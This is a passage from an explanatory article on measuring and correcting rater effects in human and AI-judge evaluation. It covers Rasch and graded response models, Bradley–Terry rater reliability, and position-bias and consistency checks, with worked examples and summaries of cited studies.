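|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient reviewer | 9 | 3 | 6 | 92.9% |
| Severe reviewer | 4 | 7 | 3 | 12.5% |

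The two allocations are equally likely, so the rule is right 52.7 per cent of the time. It does better than guessing because the gap between the scores is larger when the better answer has the higher score. Whatever the two scales look like, giving the better answer to the lenient reviewer makes the top score higher and the bottom score lower than giving it to the other reviewer.

The result extends to more reviewers and longer lists. When different reviewers score two items, comparing the average or median scores can't guarantee beating a guess, however many reviewers take part. Pairing the reviewers, applying the random rule to each pair and taking a majority vote does guarantee it. Wang and Shah also prove that, if every true order is equally likely beforehand, a method based on scores can beat any method based on rankings at recovering the full order of a longer list.

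The guaranteed advantage can be very small. If the severe reviewer had given 2 and 1 and the lenient one 10 and 9, the rule would be right only 50.6 per cent of the time. The rule can also lose accuracy when the reviewers' scales are comparable. In a simulation with two perfectly calibrated reviewers, always choosing the higher score was right every time, while a version of the random rule that did well with a biased reviewer was right only a little over 60 per cent of the time.

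The assumptions also exclude much of what happens in AI feedback. S violates them by scoring better answers lower. Two people who want different things from an answer also violate them, because there is then no single true order. So do ties, which are unavoidable on a ten-point scale. The guarantee for two reviewers still holds when there is noise, but Wang and Shah had peer review and careful laboratory tests in mind. They warn that in quick crowd tasks, workers' scores may not match their own rankings.

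Where the assumptions hold, having one reviewer score both answers works much better than the random rule. The higher score then always identifies the better answer, however strange that reviewer's scale is.

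## Models that separate raters from items

When raters score different answers, subtracting each rater's mean wrongly removes differences in answer quality along with differences in rater severity. The alternative is to fit a single model to all the scores, estimating the quality of every answer and the severity of every rater together.

Suppose P again scores only C and D, with averages of 6.5 and 8.5. Another rater, who uses the scale the same way, scores A, B and C, with averages of 2.5, 4.5 and 6.5. Subtracting each rater's mean gives C a score of −1 from P and +2 from the other rater, although both gave it the same average score. A joint model compares the two raters on C, estimates no difference in severity, and leaves all the scores unchanged.

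### Linking raters through shared items

The joint model works only if shared items connect all the raters. Suppose raters 1 and 2 both score one set of 100 answers, and raters 3 and 4 both score another set. Every answer has two scores, but the two pairs of raters share no answers, so a difference in severity between the pairs would look the same as a difference in quality between the sets. In *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) therefore recommend overlap between raters as well as three to five ratings for each output.

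If rater 2 also scores some of rater 3's answers, all four raters are connected, even though raters 1 and 4 have no answer in common. Indirect comparisons are less precise. If each score has noise with a standard deviation of one point, the estimated difference in severity between two raters who share ten answers has a standard error of 0.45 points. A comparison through a third rater, with ten shared answers at each link, has a standard error of 0.63 points. Raters' own views of particular answers would increase both standard errors.

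Some software produces estimates even for unconnected groups of raters by adding an assumption, such as that both groups are equally severe on average. The comparison between the groups then comes from that assumption. If answers are randomly allocated to large groups, it is reasonable to assume instead that the two sets of answers are equally good.

### Generalizability theory

Generalizability theory splits the variation in scores into variance components, one for each source, and uses them to predict how reliable other combinations of raters and replicates would be. Estimating all the components takes several raters who score the same items more than once. Suppose a study of this kind gives these results:

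| Source | Variance | What it represents |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 4 | Differences in quality between answers |
| Raters | 1 | Differences in severity between raters |
| Rater-by-item | 1 | Raters' stable views of particular answers |
| Replicates | 2 | Noise |

Reliability is the item variance divided by the sum of the item variance and the error variance that remains after averaging. If the same raters score every answer, their severity doesn't affect the ranking, because it shifts every answer's score by the same amount. It does affect absolute scores, such as those a developer compares with a pass mark.

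**reliability for ranking = items ÷ (items + rater-by-item ÷ number of raters + replicates ÷ number of scores)**

For absolute scores, we also add the rater variance divided by the number of raters to the denominator. The number of scores is the total that each answer receives.

| Scores for each answer | Ranking answers | Absolute scores |
|---|---|---|
| One score | 4 ÷ 7 = 0.57 | 4 ÷ 8 = 0.50 |
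| Four scores from one rater | 4 ÷ 5.5 = 0.73 | 4 ÷ 6.5 = 0.62 |
| One score from each of four raters | 4 ÷ 4.75 = 0.84 | 4 ÷ 5 = 0.80 |

Single scores from four raters are more reliable than four scores from one rater because averaging across raters reduces the effects of their severity and individual views as well as noise. Even if one rater scored each answer a thousand times, reliability would not exceed 0.80 for ranking or 0.67 for absolute scores. This limit matters for AI judges, which can easily score the same answer many times.

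The figures in the ranking column also apply only when the same raters score all the answers. If a different rater scores each answer, differences in severity can change the order too, and the reliability of a ranking based on single scores falls from 0.57 to 0.50.

A typical rater from this study would have a single-rater reliability ratio of (4 + 1) ÷ (4 + 1 + 2), or 0.71. This is higher than 0.57 because one rater's scores can't separate an answer's quality from that rater's own view of it, so both count as real differences. Similarly, Zhu argues that one AI judge under one prompt supplies no variance component of its own. Running the judge again with the same prompt measures only the randomness in how it generates text. Zhu recommends varying the wording of the instructions and estimating how much variance this causes, which is possible even for a judge that always gives the same scores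 when the prompt is the same.

Generalizability theory has no separate component for spread, so differences in spread end up in the rater-by-item component. For the scores of P and R, the item component is 1.67 and the rater-by-item component is 1.69. The whole rater-by-item component comes from P's wider spread, since P's and R's average scores put the answers in the same order. Someone who saw only the components could conclude that P and R disagree about particular answers as much as the answers differ in quality. The components also describe raters only as a group. A rater variance of 1 could mean that everyone differs a little in severity or that one person is extremely harsh.

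### The many-facet Rasch model

The many-facet Rasch model, which examination researchers often use for essay marking, estimates a severity for each rater. It predicts how a rater chooses between two adjacent scores:

**log(chance of score k ÷ chance of score k − 1) = item quality − rater severity − threshold for k**

Suppose an answer has a quality of 1 and the threshold for moving from 6 to 7 is 0.5. For a rater with a severity of 0, the right-hand side is 0.5. If that rater gives the answer either a 6 or a 7, it will be a 7 about 62 per cent of the time. For a rater with a severity of 1.5, the right-hand side is −1 and that share falls to about 27 per cent. When raters score several criteria, such as accuracy and clarity, the model subtracts another term for how hard it is to get a high score on each criterion.

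The equation shows why links are needed. If we add 1 to the quality of every answer in an unconnected group and 1 to the severity of every rater in it, none of the predictions change.

The standard version assumes that all raters share the same thresholds, so a rater who is severe about giving a 3 is equally severe about giving a 9. *When Cut Scores Impact Human Ratings* proposes an extended version in which a rater's severity can differ between thresholds. In its simulations and real data, these differences affected who passed.

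### Scores that are too regular or too erratic

The fitted model gives each rating an expected score and a variance, which is how much the actual score should vary around the expected one. Two fit statistics compare a rater's scores with these predictions. Outfit divides each squared difference between the actual and expected scores by that rating's predicted variance, then averages the results. Infit divides the sum of the squared differences by the sum of the predicted variances. Both should be close to 1 if the rater's scores vary about as much as the model predicts.

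Suppose a rater is one point away from the expected score on three answers, each with a predicted variance of 1. The fourth answer is very good, so the model predicts that nearly everyone will give it the top score, with a variance of only 0.25. The rater scores it two points below the expected score. Outfit is (1 + 1 + 1 + 16) ÷ 4 = 4.75, while infit is 7 ÷ 3.25 = 2.15. A single surprising score on a very good or very bad answer therefore affects outfit strongly, while infit depends more on the general pattern.

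A common rule of thumb accepts values from 0.5 to 1.5. A rater with higher values scores more erratically than the model predicts, perhaps because of inattention, a misread scale or unusual but consistent views. S would have very high values for one of the last two reasons. A rater with very low values scores more regularly than the model predicts. This can mean that the rater forms one overall impression and gives the same score for every criterion, or that raters have discussed their scores. Q's constant 7s could look too regular on a set of average answers and too erratic on a set of very good and very bad ones.

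Fit statistics compare a rater with the rest of the panel. The model estimates the normal amount of noise from the panel's own ratings, so if every rater is careless, they can all still have fit values near 1.

### Nine language models on a human scale

Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, used the many-facet Rasch model to compare AI raters with people. They began with 50,070 social media comments that 11,143 people had rated for hatefulness by answering ten questions, from whether a comment was respectful to whether it called for mass killing. They fixed each comment's hatefulness and each question's difficulty at the values estimated from people's ratings, then estimated the severity of nine language models on 70 of the comments, each with more than 200 human annotations. These 70 comments were in effect anchor items that put people and models on one scale.

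Severity here means reluctance to call a comment hateful. All nine models were less severe than the median person, so they called comments hateful more readily. Severity was −0.18 for GPT-5.4 and −0.76 for GPT-OSS 120B. This means that, on the same comment and question, GPT-OSS had 1.8 times the odds of GPT-5.4 of choosing the more hateful of two adjacent responses. Among 33 models, those with higher scores on a general capability index tended to be more severe, with a correlation of 0.52, but several models came from the same companies, so they are not 33 independent cases.

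The models' overall severity concealed large differences between questions. They were especially likely to label a comment as hate speech, but less likely than their overall severity predicted to agree that a comment dehumanised people or called for violence. For example, 65 per cent of people thought a profane comment telling an immigrant to learn the language was dehumanising, but only two of the nine models agreed. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that the models read these more severe questions more literally than people do.

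The analysis also revealed a problem that agreement statistics did not show. On the question about violence, the models agreed well with each other, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.76. But the thresholds between the five possible responses were out of order, so at least one middle response was never the most likely choice at any level of hatefulness, and the models were not using the responses as five distinct steps. The usual remedy is to merge neighbouring responses, which had already been done for several questions in the original dataset because human raters had similar trouble.

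An AI rater's severity can also change with its instructions. Reversing the order of the questions cut GPT-OSS's odds of choosing a more hateful response by almost half, although the reversal had a statistically significant effect on only four models, the four with the lowest capability scores. Changes to the instructions can have much larger effects. In *AI Rater Discrimination Depends on Scoring Protocol in Complex Clinical Decision-Making* (2026), switching between two scoring protocols moved the average scores of four AI raters by 22 to 46 points on a 100-point scale. The shifts differed enough between raters that a severity ranking from one protocol was unreliable under the other. A severity estimate therefore applies to a model under one particular set of instructions.

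*Judging the Judges* applied the same kind of analysis to scores for student writing and found that a language model was about as severe overall as a human expert.

### Correcting human labels

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the model to ratings that OpenAI had collected in early research on using human feedback to train models to summarise text. Fifteen raters scored summaries of news articles from 1 to 7 for coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. The summaries came from 19 sources, mostly language models but also people and a simple method that copied an article's first three sentences. This version of the Rasch model gave each rater their own thresholds between scores. A rater with widely spaced thresholds tends to stay in the middle of the scale, because only a big change in quality moves them to the next score.

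T5, which was not trained on human feedback, had the highest average raw score of the language models. After the correction, two models trained on human feedback ranked highest, above T5 and the human-written summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that relying on raw averages might lead developers to choose the wrong system.

The new ranking is still uncertain, though. The researchers fitted a separate model to each of the 19 sources because they couldn't estimate a single model for all of them. Each model has its own zero point, and the paper describes no step that aligns them. A source's corrected average could therefore be higher because its summaries were better or because its zero point was lower, as with the two unconnected pairs of raters.

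The paper also reports that most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on. As far as that is true, a severe rater lowered every source's average alike, so severity can't explain a big change in the ranking. (It can't be true of every article, because 6,312 ratings of 639 articles is only about ten ratings per article.)

The findings about individual raters are more useful. One rater, R10, stood out for severe ratings and for staying in the middle of the scale across many of the sources. A developer could review that rater's work or offer more training. But some of these estimates come from few ratings, and the researchers describe the study as a proof of concept.

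### The graded response model

The Rasch model treats all raters as equally sharp, apart from what the fit statistics reveal. The graded response model adds a discrimination parameter, *a*, and predicts the chance that a score is at least k:

**chance of score k or higher = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (item quality − cut-off for k)))**

The formula can be understood as describing a rater who forms an impression equal to the item's quality plus some noise, then gives the highest score whose cut-off the impression reaches. The noise has a standard deviation of about 1.8 ÷ *a*, so a rater with a high *a* separates good answers from bad ones more sharply. If an answer has a quality of 1 and the cut-off for a 7 is 0.5, the chance of a 7 or higher is 73 per cent when *a* is 2 and 56 per cent when *a* is 0.5. The chance of exactly 7 is the chance of 7 or higher minus the chance of 8 or higher.

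With personal cut-offs, the model can also describe differences in scale use. A rater like R, who rarely scores outside 6 to 8, would have a very low cut-off for a 6 and a very high one for a 9. But estimating a cut-off requires a reasonable number of scores on both sides of it. R never gave a 9, so the model can't locate that cut-off from R's scores.

### Seven AI judges and three small prompt changes

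Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, used this model to test whether AI judges are stable. They ran seven judges at temperature 0, a setting meant to make a judge's output the same each time. This left no random variation to study, so they had each judge score the same items with the original prompt and three altered versions: one with misspelt words, one with extra line breaks and one with five words replaced by synonyms. They fitted the model to each judge's scores, giving every version of the prompt its own discrimination and cut-offs but assuming that each item's underlying quality stayed the same across versions.

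They then applied two thresholds. The first was for consistency between the four versions of the prompt. For each version, the researchers grouped items by score and calculated how much estimated quality varied within a group, on average. They divided the standard deviation of the four averages by their mean and accepted results up to 0.10. The second threshold required a reliability of at least 0.70, where reliability is the variance of the quality estimates divided by the sum of that variance and the uncertainty in the estimates.

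The judges scored items from four datasets: news summaries (SummEval), conversation replies (TopicalChat), chatbot answers (HelpSteer-2), and generated or edited images (ImagenHub). The table covers six of the judges and shows the number of criteria on which each one met both thresholds.

| Judge | Summaries (4 criteria) | Conversation (5) | Chatbot answers (5) | Images (6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
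| GPT-4o | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The seventh judge, GPT-4o-mini, met both thresholds on two of the four criteria for summaries and on none for images. The other six met both in only 13 of 120 cases. Consistency was the main obstacle, since they met the reliability threshold in 98 cases and the consistency threshold in 16. All these models are old, so the results are weak evidence about the best current judges.

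The consistency measure doesn't directly show how often a small change to the prompt changes a score. If misspelt words made a judge raise every score by one point, the same items would still be grouped together, and the measure would show no change. The measure can also exaggerate small changes when a scale has many points, because items with the same score then tend to be very similar, so the mean that the researchers divide by is small. This may partly explain why no judge passed the consistency test on images, which were scored on an 11-point scale, although the judges' reliability on images was between 0.80 and 0.96.

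The prompts may have caused some of the instability. As printed in the paper, the prompt for summaries gives the scoring scale as 1 to 3 in one line and 1 to 5 in another, and the prompt for conversation has a similar contradiction. Choi and colleagues found that more detailed instructions often made judges more consistent on conversation, particularly when the judges also had to explain their reasoning.

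### Does low reliability mean that a model can't judge?

Choi and colleagues take a missed reliability threshold as a sign that the model is fundamentally unsuited to judging. Zhu objects that a judge's reliability figure, like the reliability ratio for a single rater, would also fall if the same judge scored less varied items. Zhu credits Choi and colleagues with varying the prompt, which provides information about the judge but doesn't remove the items' influence on the ratio.

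The study's results support the objection. When the seven judges rated whether a reply was understandable, all had reliabilities between 0.34 and 0.53, including those that exceeded 0.9 on other criteria. It seems more likely that the yes-or-no scale gave too little information, or that nearly all the replies were understandable, than that all seven models couldn't judge this. The scale also matters for other criteria. GPT-4o's reliability for how natural a reply sounded was 0.57 on a three-point scale and 0.95 on a five-point scale.

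A low value is still a useful warning that the scores separate these items poorly on this scale. To find out whether the judge is the cause, a developer could give other judges the same items and scale, or check the judge's scores against gold items.

### What each model needs and what it misses

| Model | Data it needs | What it estimates | What it can't separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalizability theory | Several raters on the same items, with replicates | How much severity, own views and noise matter across a group of raters | Own views from differences in spread |
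| Many-facet Rasch model | Raters linked by shared items | Each rater's severity and fit | Carelessness from unusual but consistent views |
| Graded response model | Linked raters, or several prompts for one judge, with enough ratings at each score | Each rater's or prompt's discrimination and cut-offs | Noise from views that other raters don't share |

Repeated ratings would help with the problems in the last two rows, just as they help distinguish careless from reasoned disagreement. Sachdeva and Boudol had only one rating per comment from each AI rater, so they can't make this distinction in their main results.

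Adding replicates does not reveal an error that all the raters share. If every rater gives two extra points to an answer because it cites an impressive but invented court case, each of these models treats the answer as two points better. The fit statistics look normal because the raters agree. Adding more raters who make the same mistake narrows the uncertainty around the wrong estimate.

The problem is worse when all the ratings come from one judge, as in the study by Choi and colleagues. There, "quality" means whatever the judge's scores have in common across four almost identical prompts, including any mistake that the judge always makes. The image judges had reliabilities of at least 0.80, but their scores had almost no correlation with people's. Either the judges were consistently measuring something other than what people cared about, or the human scores were very noisy, and the reliability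 figures can't be used to tell which.

Detecting an error that all the raters share requires information from outside their ratings. One option is to include gold items and fix their quality at the known values, much as Sachdeva and Boudol fixed the hatefulness of comments at values from human ratings. If all the raters then score a flawed gold answer far above its expected score, the misfit reveals the error. Values from human ratings can expose errors that only AI judges make, but not errors that people also make.

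### Ratings that the model doesn't explain

*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* examines the variation in ratings that a many-facet Rasch model leaves unexplained after accounting for summary quality, rater severity, criteria and thresholds. It uses 1,600 news summaries that eight people and 17 small open-weight language models rated on four criteria. For each summary and criterion, the researchers calculated "residual hardness", the average distance between the actual ratings and the ratings expected under the Rasch model, separately for people and AI judges.

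The two groups agreed moderately about which summaries were good, with a rank correlation of 0.37 between their quality estimates, but barely agreed about which ratings were hard, with a correlation of 0.09. Limiting the comparison to the three human experts and the seven largest AI judges raised the correlation for quality to 0.69, but the correlation for hardness stayed at 0.09.

Noise could explain some of this gap. The estimate of a summary's quality uses 32 human ratings (eight people rating four criteria), while each hardness figure uses only eight, and noisier figures correlate less. Averaging hardness over the four criteria raised the correlation to 0.18, which is still low.

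The groups also had trouble with different criteria. The researchers called a rating hard if its residual was above the median for its group.

| Criterion | Hard for people | Hard for AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency with the article | 50.8% | 74.7% |
| Coherence | 57.3% | 34.8% |
| Relevance | 43.0% | 41.6% |
| Fluency | 48.9% | 48.9% |

The researchers suggest that consistency is hard for AI judges because it requires checking facts against the article. But a large residual doesn't necessarily mean that a rating was difficult. The model gives each summary a single quality for all four criteria, so it predicts a high consistency score for a summary that is fluent, relevant and coherent. If such a summary contains an obvious falsehood and every judge correctly gives it a 1 for consistency, the residuals will be large even though the judges agree. The researchers acknowledge that residual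 hardness can reflect structure missing from the model as well as disagreement between raters.

Small residuals are just as ambiguous, because a rating can look easy when all the judges overlook the same error. This limits one proposed use of the method, sending people the summaries that they find easy and AI judges find hard. The researchers trained a classifier to recognise these summaries from features such as length and the number of digits. Given one such summary and one other, it ranked them correctly 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

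## When the rater only picks the better of two answers

Most reward models learn from choices between two answers, which avoid many of the problems with scales. If P and R each picked the answer they scored higher on average, they would make the same choice for every pair, even though R's scores are higher on average and cover a quarter of the range. The offset doesn't affect the choice because it raises both scores by the same amount, and the spread doesn't affect it because halving every score would leave the same answer ahead.

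Noise can still push the worse answer ahead, so discrimination still matters. S, who reverses the scale, would still nearly always pick the worse answer. A new problem is that Q, who sees no difference between the answers, has to pick one if the form has no tie option, and may pick the first every time. A tie option brings back some scale use, because raters differ in how big a difference they need to see before they name a winner.

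### Sensitivity and position preference

The standard reward model gives every rater the same chance of picking the better answer in a given pair. A rater-specific version of the Bradley–Terry model adds two numbers for each rater:

**chance of picking the first answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(sensitivity × quality gap + position term)))**

The quality gap is the first answer's quality minus the second's. Sensitivity is how strongly the rater's choice depends on that gap. It is high when the rater's spread is large relative to the noise, so it is the pairwise counterpart of discrimination. The position term is positive if the rater favours the first answer and negative if they favour the second.

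Suppose one answer is 1.1 units better than the other and the rater has no position preference.

| Sensitivity | Picks the better answer | Makes the same choice twice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 75% | 62.5% |
| 2 | 90% | 82% |

A rater with a sensitivity of 1 who judges the same pair twice picks the better answer both times in 56.25 per cent of cases (0.75 × 0.75) and the worse answer both times in 6.25 per cent (0.25 × 0.25). The two choices therefore match in 62.5 per cent of cases, not far above the 50 per cent expected from coin tosses.

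With a position term of 0.5, the same rater picks the better answer 83 per cent of the time when it comes first and 65 per cent when it comes second. The average is 74 per cent, almost the same as before, so overall accuracy hardly reveals the position preference.

### Noise or a different taste

In the model, a rater who picks the better answer in 75 per cent of these pairs has a sensitivity of 1. The rater may be noisy, and would then repeat 62.5 per cent of the choices if shown the pairs again. Or the rater may have a steady taste that conflicts with the general view in a quarter of the pairs, and would then repeat every choice.

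As with scores, telling the two raters apart requires repeating the same pairs, and collecting choices on new pairs wouldn't help. The exception is when somebody already suspects a particular taste, such as a liking for short answers. They can then add answer length to the model and see whether it explains the choices.

### Fixing the quality scale

Sensitivity also has no natural unit. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Finding the Signal in the Spam* that choices depend only on sensitivity multiplied by the quality gap, so doubling every answer's quality and halving every rater's sensitivity leaves all the predictions unchanged. The paper sets the scale by giving answer quality a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

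This makes sensitivity depend on the set of answers. A rater whose sensitivity was 1 on the original scale now has a sensitivity of 2 on a set with a true standard deviation of 2, but only 0.5 on a set of similar answers with a standard deviation of 0.5. A developer again needs anchor items to compare raters who judged different sets.

The direction of the scale is uncertain too. If every quality and every sensitivity changes sign, the predictions again stay the same. The analyst can't tell from the choices alone whether most raters are right and a few are reversed, or the other way round, and so has to assume that most raters do better than chance or check some raters against gold pairs.

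### Crowd-BT and later models

Models of each worker's reliability in pairwise choices go back mainly to Crowd-BT, which Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013) introduced in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*. (They credit Volkovs and Zemel with an earlier model that gave each annotator a noise level but couldn't tell a random worker from a reversed one.) If p is the ordinary Bradley–Terry chance of picking the better answer, Crowd-BT uses:

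**chance of picking the better answer = reliability × p + (1 − reliability) × (1 − p)**

A reliability of 1 gives the ordinary model, 0.5 describes a worker who chooses at random, and 0 describes one who answers as if asked for the worse answer. *Bayesian Decision Process for Cost-Efficient Dynamic Ranking via Crowdsourcing* (2016) notes that even a worker with a reliability of 1 sometimes picks the worse answer.

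Reliability and sensitivity describe different kinds of mistake. A worker with a Crowd-BT reliability of 0.8 picks the better answer 65 per cent of the time when the gap between the answers is 1.1, and so does a worker with a sensitivity of 0.56. When the gap is 4, the first worker is right 79 per cent of the time and the second 90 per cent. Crowd-BT therefore suits people who sometimes click without reading, while sensitivity suits people who read carefully but can't see small differences.

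A simulation by Chen and colleagues showed the reversal problem clearly. Its annotators were right only a third of the time on average. With every annotator initially treated as reliable, Crowd-BT put only 11 per cent of pairs in the right order. This rose to 90 per cent when each annotator was first checked on five gold pairs.

The results were less dramatic with real workers. In the same study, 624 people picked the harder of two reading passages whose reading levels were known. At its best setting, Crowd-BT put 69.8 per cent of pairs in the right order, compared with 68.2 per cent for the ordinary model. The study estimated that about half the workers were perfect. These individual estimates are rough because the average worker made only about 20 choices, and someone who is right 75 per cent of the time could easily get anything from 11 to 19 of those right.

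Shejole and colleagues found an even smaller gain for their sensitivity model, from 79.0 to 79.2 per cent accuracy, on about 250,000 choices of the older of two faces. The gain may have been small because the dataset's creators had already removed workers who failed gold pairs. When the researchers added simulated spammers, the rater-specific models performed much better than the ordinary one.

*Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* (2019) proposed FactorBT, a model in which a worker sometimes judges items by quality and otherwise follows irrelevant features, such as which side of the screen an item is on.

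### Four checks on a rater's choices

Four checks can reveal these problems without fitting a model. The table shows what to expect from three invented raters when the form has no tie option and shows the two answers in each new pair in random order.

| Check | Tosses a coin | Always picks the first | Has a steady but unusual taste |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the pair in the same order | Same answer 50% of the time | Same answer every time | Same answer every time |
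| Swap the order | Same answer 50% of the time | Same answer never | Same answer every time |
| Look for cycles in sets of three | 25% of sets | 25% of sets | None, if the taste gives a clear order |
| Present two identical answers | Picks the first 50% of the time | Picks the first every time | Shows no position preference |

The swap is essential because a rater who always picks the first answer looks perfectly consistent when a pair is repeated in the same order. But a changed choice after a swap doesn't prove position preference, since noise changes choices too. With a gap of 1.1, a rater with a sensitivity of 1 and no position preference picks the same position twice in 37.5 per cent of pairs. Adding the position term of 0.5 raises this only to 40 per cent. The preference shows more clearly in the imbalance between positions, as the rater now picks the first position twice in 29 per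 cent of pairs and the second twice in only 11 per cent.

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) swaps the order of the two answers and uses a measure that deliberately combines position preference and randomness. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) counts a choice that flips after a swap as a tie. Four language models choosing the more relevant of two passages had tie rates from about 24 to over 45 per cent. Passage order, noise in the judges' choices, or both could have caused these ties, and the rates don't measure how much each contributed.

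A cycle occurs when a rater prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Noise can cause this even when the answers clearly differ. If A is 1.1 units better than B, and B is 1.1 units better than C, a rater with a sensitivity of 1 produces a cycle 11 per cent of the time. Repeating each pair and taking the majority choice removes most of these accidental cycles.

The remaining cycles may come from a rater who uses different criteria for different pairs. Suppose a rater picks the more accurate answer when the difference in accuracy is obvious, and otherwise picks the shorter one. Answer A is slightly more accurate than B, and B is slightly more accurate than C, but A is the longest and C the shortest. The rater picks B over A and C over B because each is shorter, but picks A over C because the difference in accuracy between those two is obvious.

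*TrustJudge* (2025) also counts it as inconsistent when a judge calls A and B a tie and B and C a tie, but picks a winner between A and C. This seems too strict, because two differences too small to notice can add up to a noticeable one.

All these checks depend on how close the answers are. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that inconsistency is therefore a poor guide to how well an AI judge recovers a human ranking, since the pairs that cause most of the inconsistency often matter least for the ranking. The model supports part of this argument, because a rater with a sensitivity of 2 judging answers with a gap of 0.55 repeats choices exactly as often as a rater with a sensitivity of 1 judging answers with a gap of 1.1. Two raters' rates are comparable only if they judged the same pairs, or pairs of similar difficulty.

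### Choosing between identical answers

In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) use "dark current" to describe an AI judge picking a winner between two identical inputs when it could have called a tie. The term comes from light sensors, where it means the signal a sensor produces in complete darkness.

In the first test, three fairly small models at temperature 0 each judged 40 pairs of identical ordinary text, 40 pairs of empty answers and 40 pairs containing only spaces. All three called a tie on every pair of ordinary text, but Llama 3.1 8B picked a winner on every empty pair and every pair of spaces. Pooling its results would show it picking a winner 67 per cent of the time and suggest a general fault, when the fault appeared only on blank inputs. The 40 calls for each kind of blank input repeated a single prompt, so each kind amounts to one test case.

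The models did much worse on 60 pairs of differently worded answers that met the same requirements. Each model saw every pair in both orders.

| Judge | Same answer both times | Same position both times | One tie, one choice | Tie both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 | 58 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 27 | 32 | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0 | 5 | 21 | 34 |

Llama and the smaller Qwen model named a winner almost every time, but Llama nearly always chose by position, while Qwen often chose the same answer regardless of position. Qwen's consistent choices aren't necessarily mistakes, because two answers that meet the same requirements can still differ in style or clarity. All three models had passed the test with identical text, so that test can miss a strong position preference that appears when the wording differs.

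The main study tested whether judges that pass the identical-answer test are also useful. It used 102 tasks from RewardBench 2, a public set of answers labelled as better or worse. For each task, the judge compared the better answer with an exact copy of itself and, in both orders, with a worse answer of similar length. The neutral prompt asked which answer was better, and the strict prompt told the judge to name a winner only if the advantage was material. The researchers later ran the same tasks on two more judges, Qwen3.8 and gpt-oss-120b.

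| Judge and prompt | Winners named in 102 identical pairs | Correct choices out of 204 | Ties | Wrong choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B, neutral | 0 | 168 | 1 | 35 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, strict | 0 | 120 | 67 | 16 |
| Qwen3.6 35B, neutral | 0 | 178 | 3 | 23 |
| Qwen3.6 35B, strict | 0 | 162 | 14 | 28 |
| Qwen3.8, neutral | 0 | 185 | 1 | 18 |
| Qwen3.8, strict | 0 | 183 | 2 | 19 |
| gpt-oss-120b, neutral | 2 | 182 | 12 | 10 |
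| gpt-oss-120b, strict | 0 | 177 | 15 | 12 |

(One response from Qwen2.5 under the strict prompt was invalid.)

Qwen2.5 passed the identical-answer test under the strict prompt but found the better answer only 59 per cent of the time. A judge like Q, which called everything a tie, would also pass this test but be useless. Under the neutral prompt, gpt-oss-120b found the better answer 89 per cent of the time, but it was the only judge to name a winner between identical answers. It did so in two of 102 cases, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 6 per cent, so it missed the study's requirement to show a rate below 5 per cent. Even zero cases in 102 would be compatible with a rate of up to 2.9 per cent.

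The strict prompt raised Qwen2.5's accuracy when it named a winner from 83 to 88 per cent, but it also produced more ties. A developer who can discard tied pairs may prefer the strict prompt, while one who needs a winner for every pair probably won't.

An average over many tasks can also hide a serious weakness. In a further test with 485 tasks, Qwen3.5 35B never named a winner between identical answers. Under the strict prompt, it picked the better answer 80 per cent of the time overall, but only 38 per cent of the time on tasks about following precise instructions. Usami and colleagues treated the benchmark's labels as correct throughout and didn't check them against human preferences.

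### Do scores and choices agree?

A rater who scores answer A higher than answer B should also pick A when shown the two together. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) reported in *Peering Through Preferences* that raters often don't. Scores from 1 to 7 disagreed with choices in 58 per cent of 500 comparisons by people, and in 59.4 per cent of about 42,000 comparisons by GPT-3.5-Turbo, a model now long out of date.

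These figures count ties as disagreements, such as when both answers scored 6 and the annotator then picked one. They therefore don't mean that the higher-scoring answer usually lost. Ties are likely because GPT-3.5-Turbo gave mostly 5s and 6s, and people gave many 7s. The study also collected the scores and choices independently, so some of the human disagreement may be between different people. Pairs with conflicting results were closer in perceived quality, which is what either noise or ties would produce.

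Some disagreement would remain even without ties. If a rater's scores and choices each favour the better answer 75 per cent of the time, with independent noise, the two agree only 62.5 per cent of the time. A fair test would compare how often scores and choices disagree with how often two rounds of scores disagree and how often two rounds of choices disagree.

Later work on AI judges shows that a judge can pick the better of two answers even when it gives both the same score. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 scored answers from 0 to 100 and also chose between them in 7,000 pairs. In 3,662 pairs, its scores tied although the reference preferred one answer. When GPT-5 compared these answers directly, it named a winner 97.9 per cent of the time, and its accuracy was 78.5 per cent.

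*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found average score gaps of only 0.19 points for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini on a 10-point scale. Both judges still picked winners when they had to choose, but on many questions the winner changed from one run to the next. These results are compatible with GPT-5's. A choice between two answers with the same score may reflect a small real difference or just noise, and repeating the choice with the answers in both orders helps to show which.

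The most useful evidence on human raters comes from professional translators. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) had the same three people judge each translation in three ways. They marked errors in one translation at a time, and a formula turned these into a score. They also marked errors in two translations side by side, and simply picked the better of two. The single-translation scores agreed with the simple choices for 57 per cent of Chinese–English pairs and 54 per cent of English–German pairs, counting ties. These figures combine the three people's judgments, so they don't show how consistent any one translator was. The single-translation scores also dated from 2023 and the other judgments from 2024, so the translators' standards may have changed in between.

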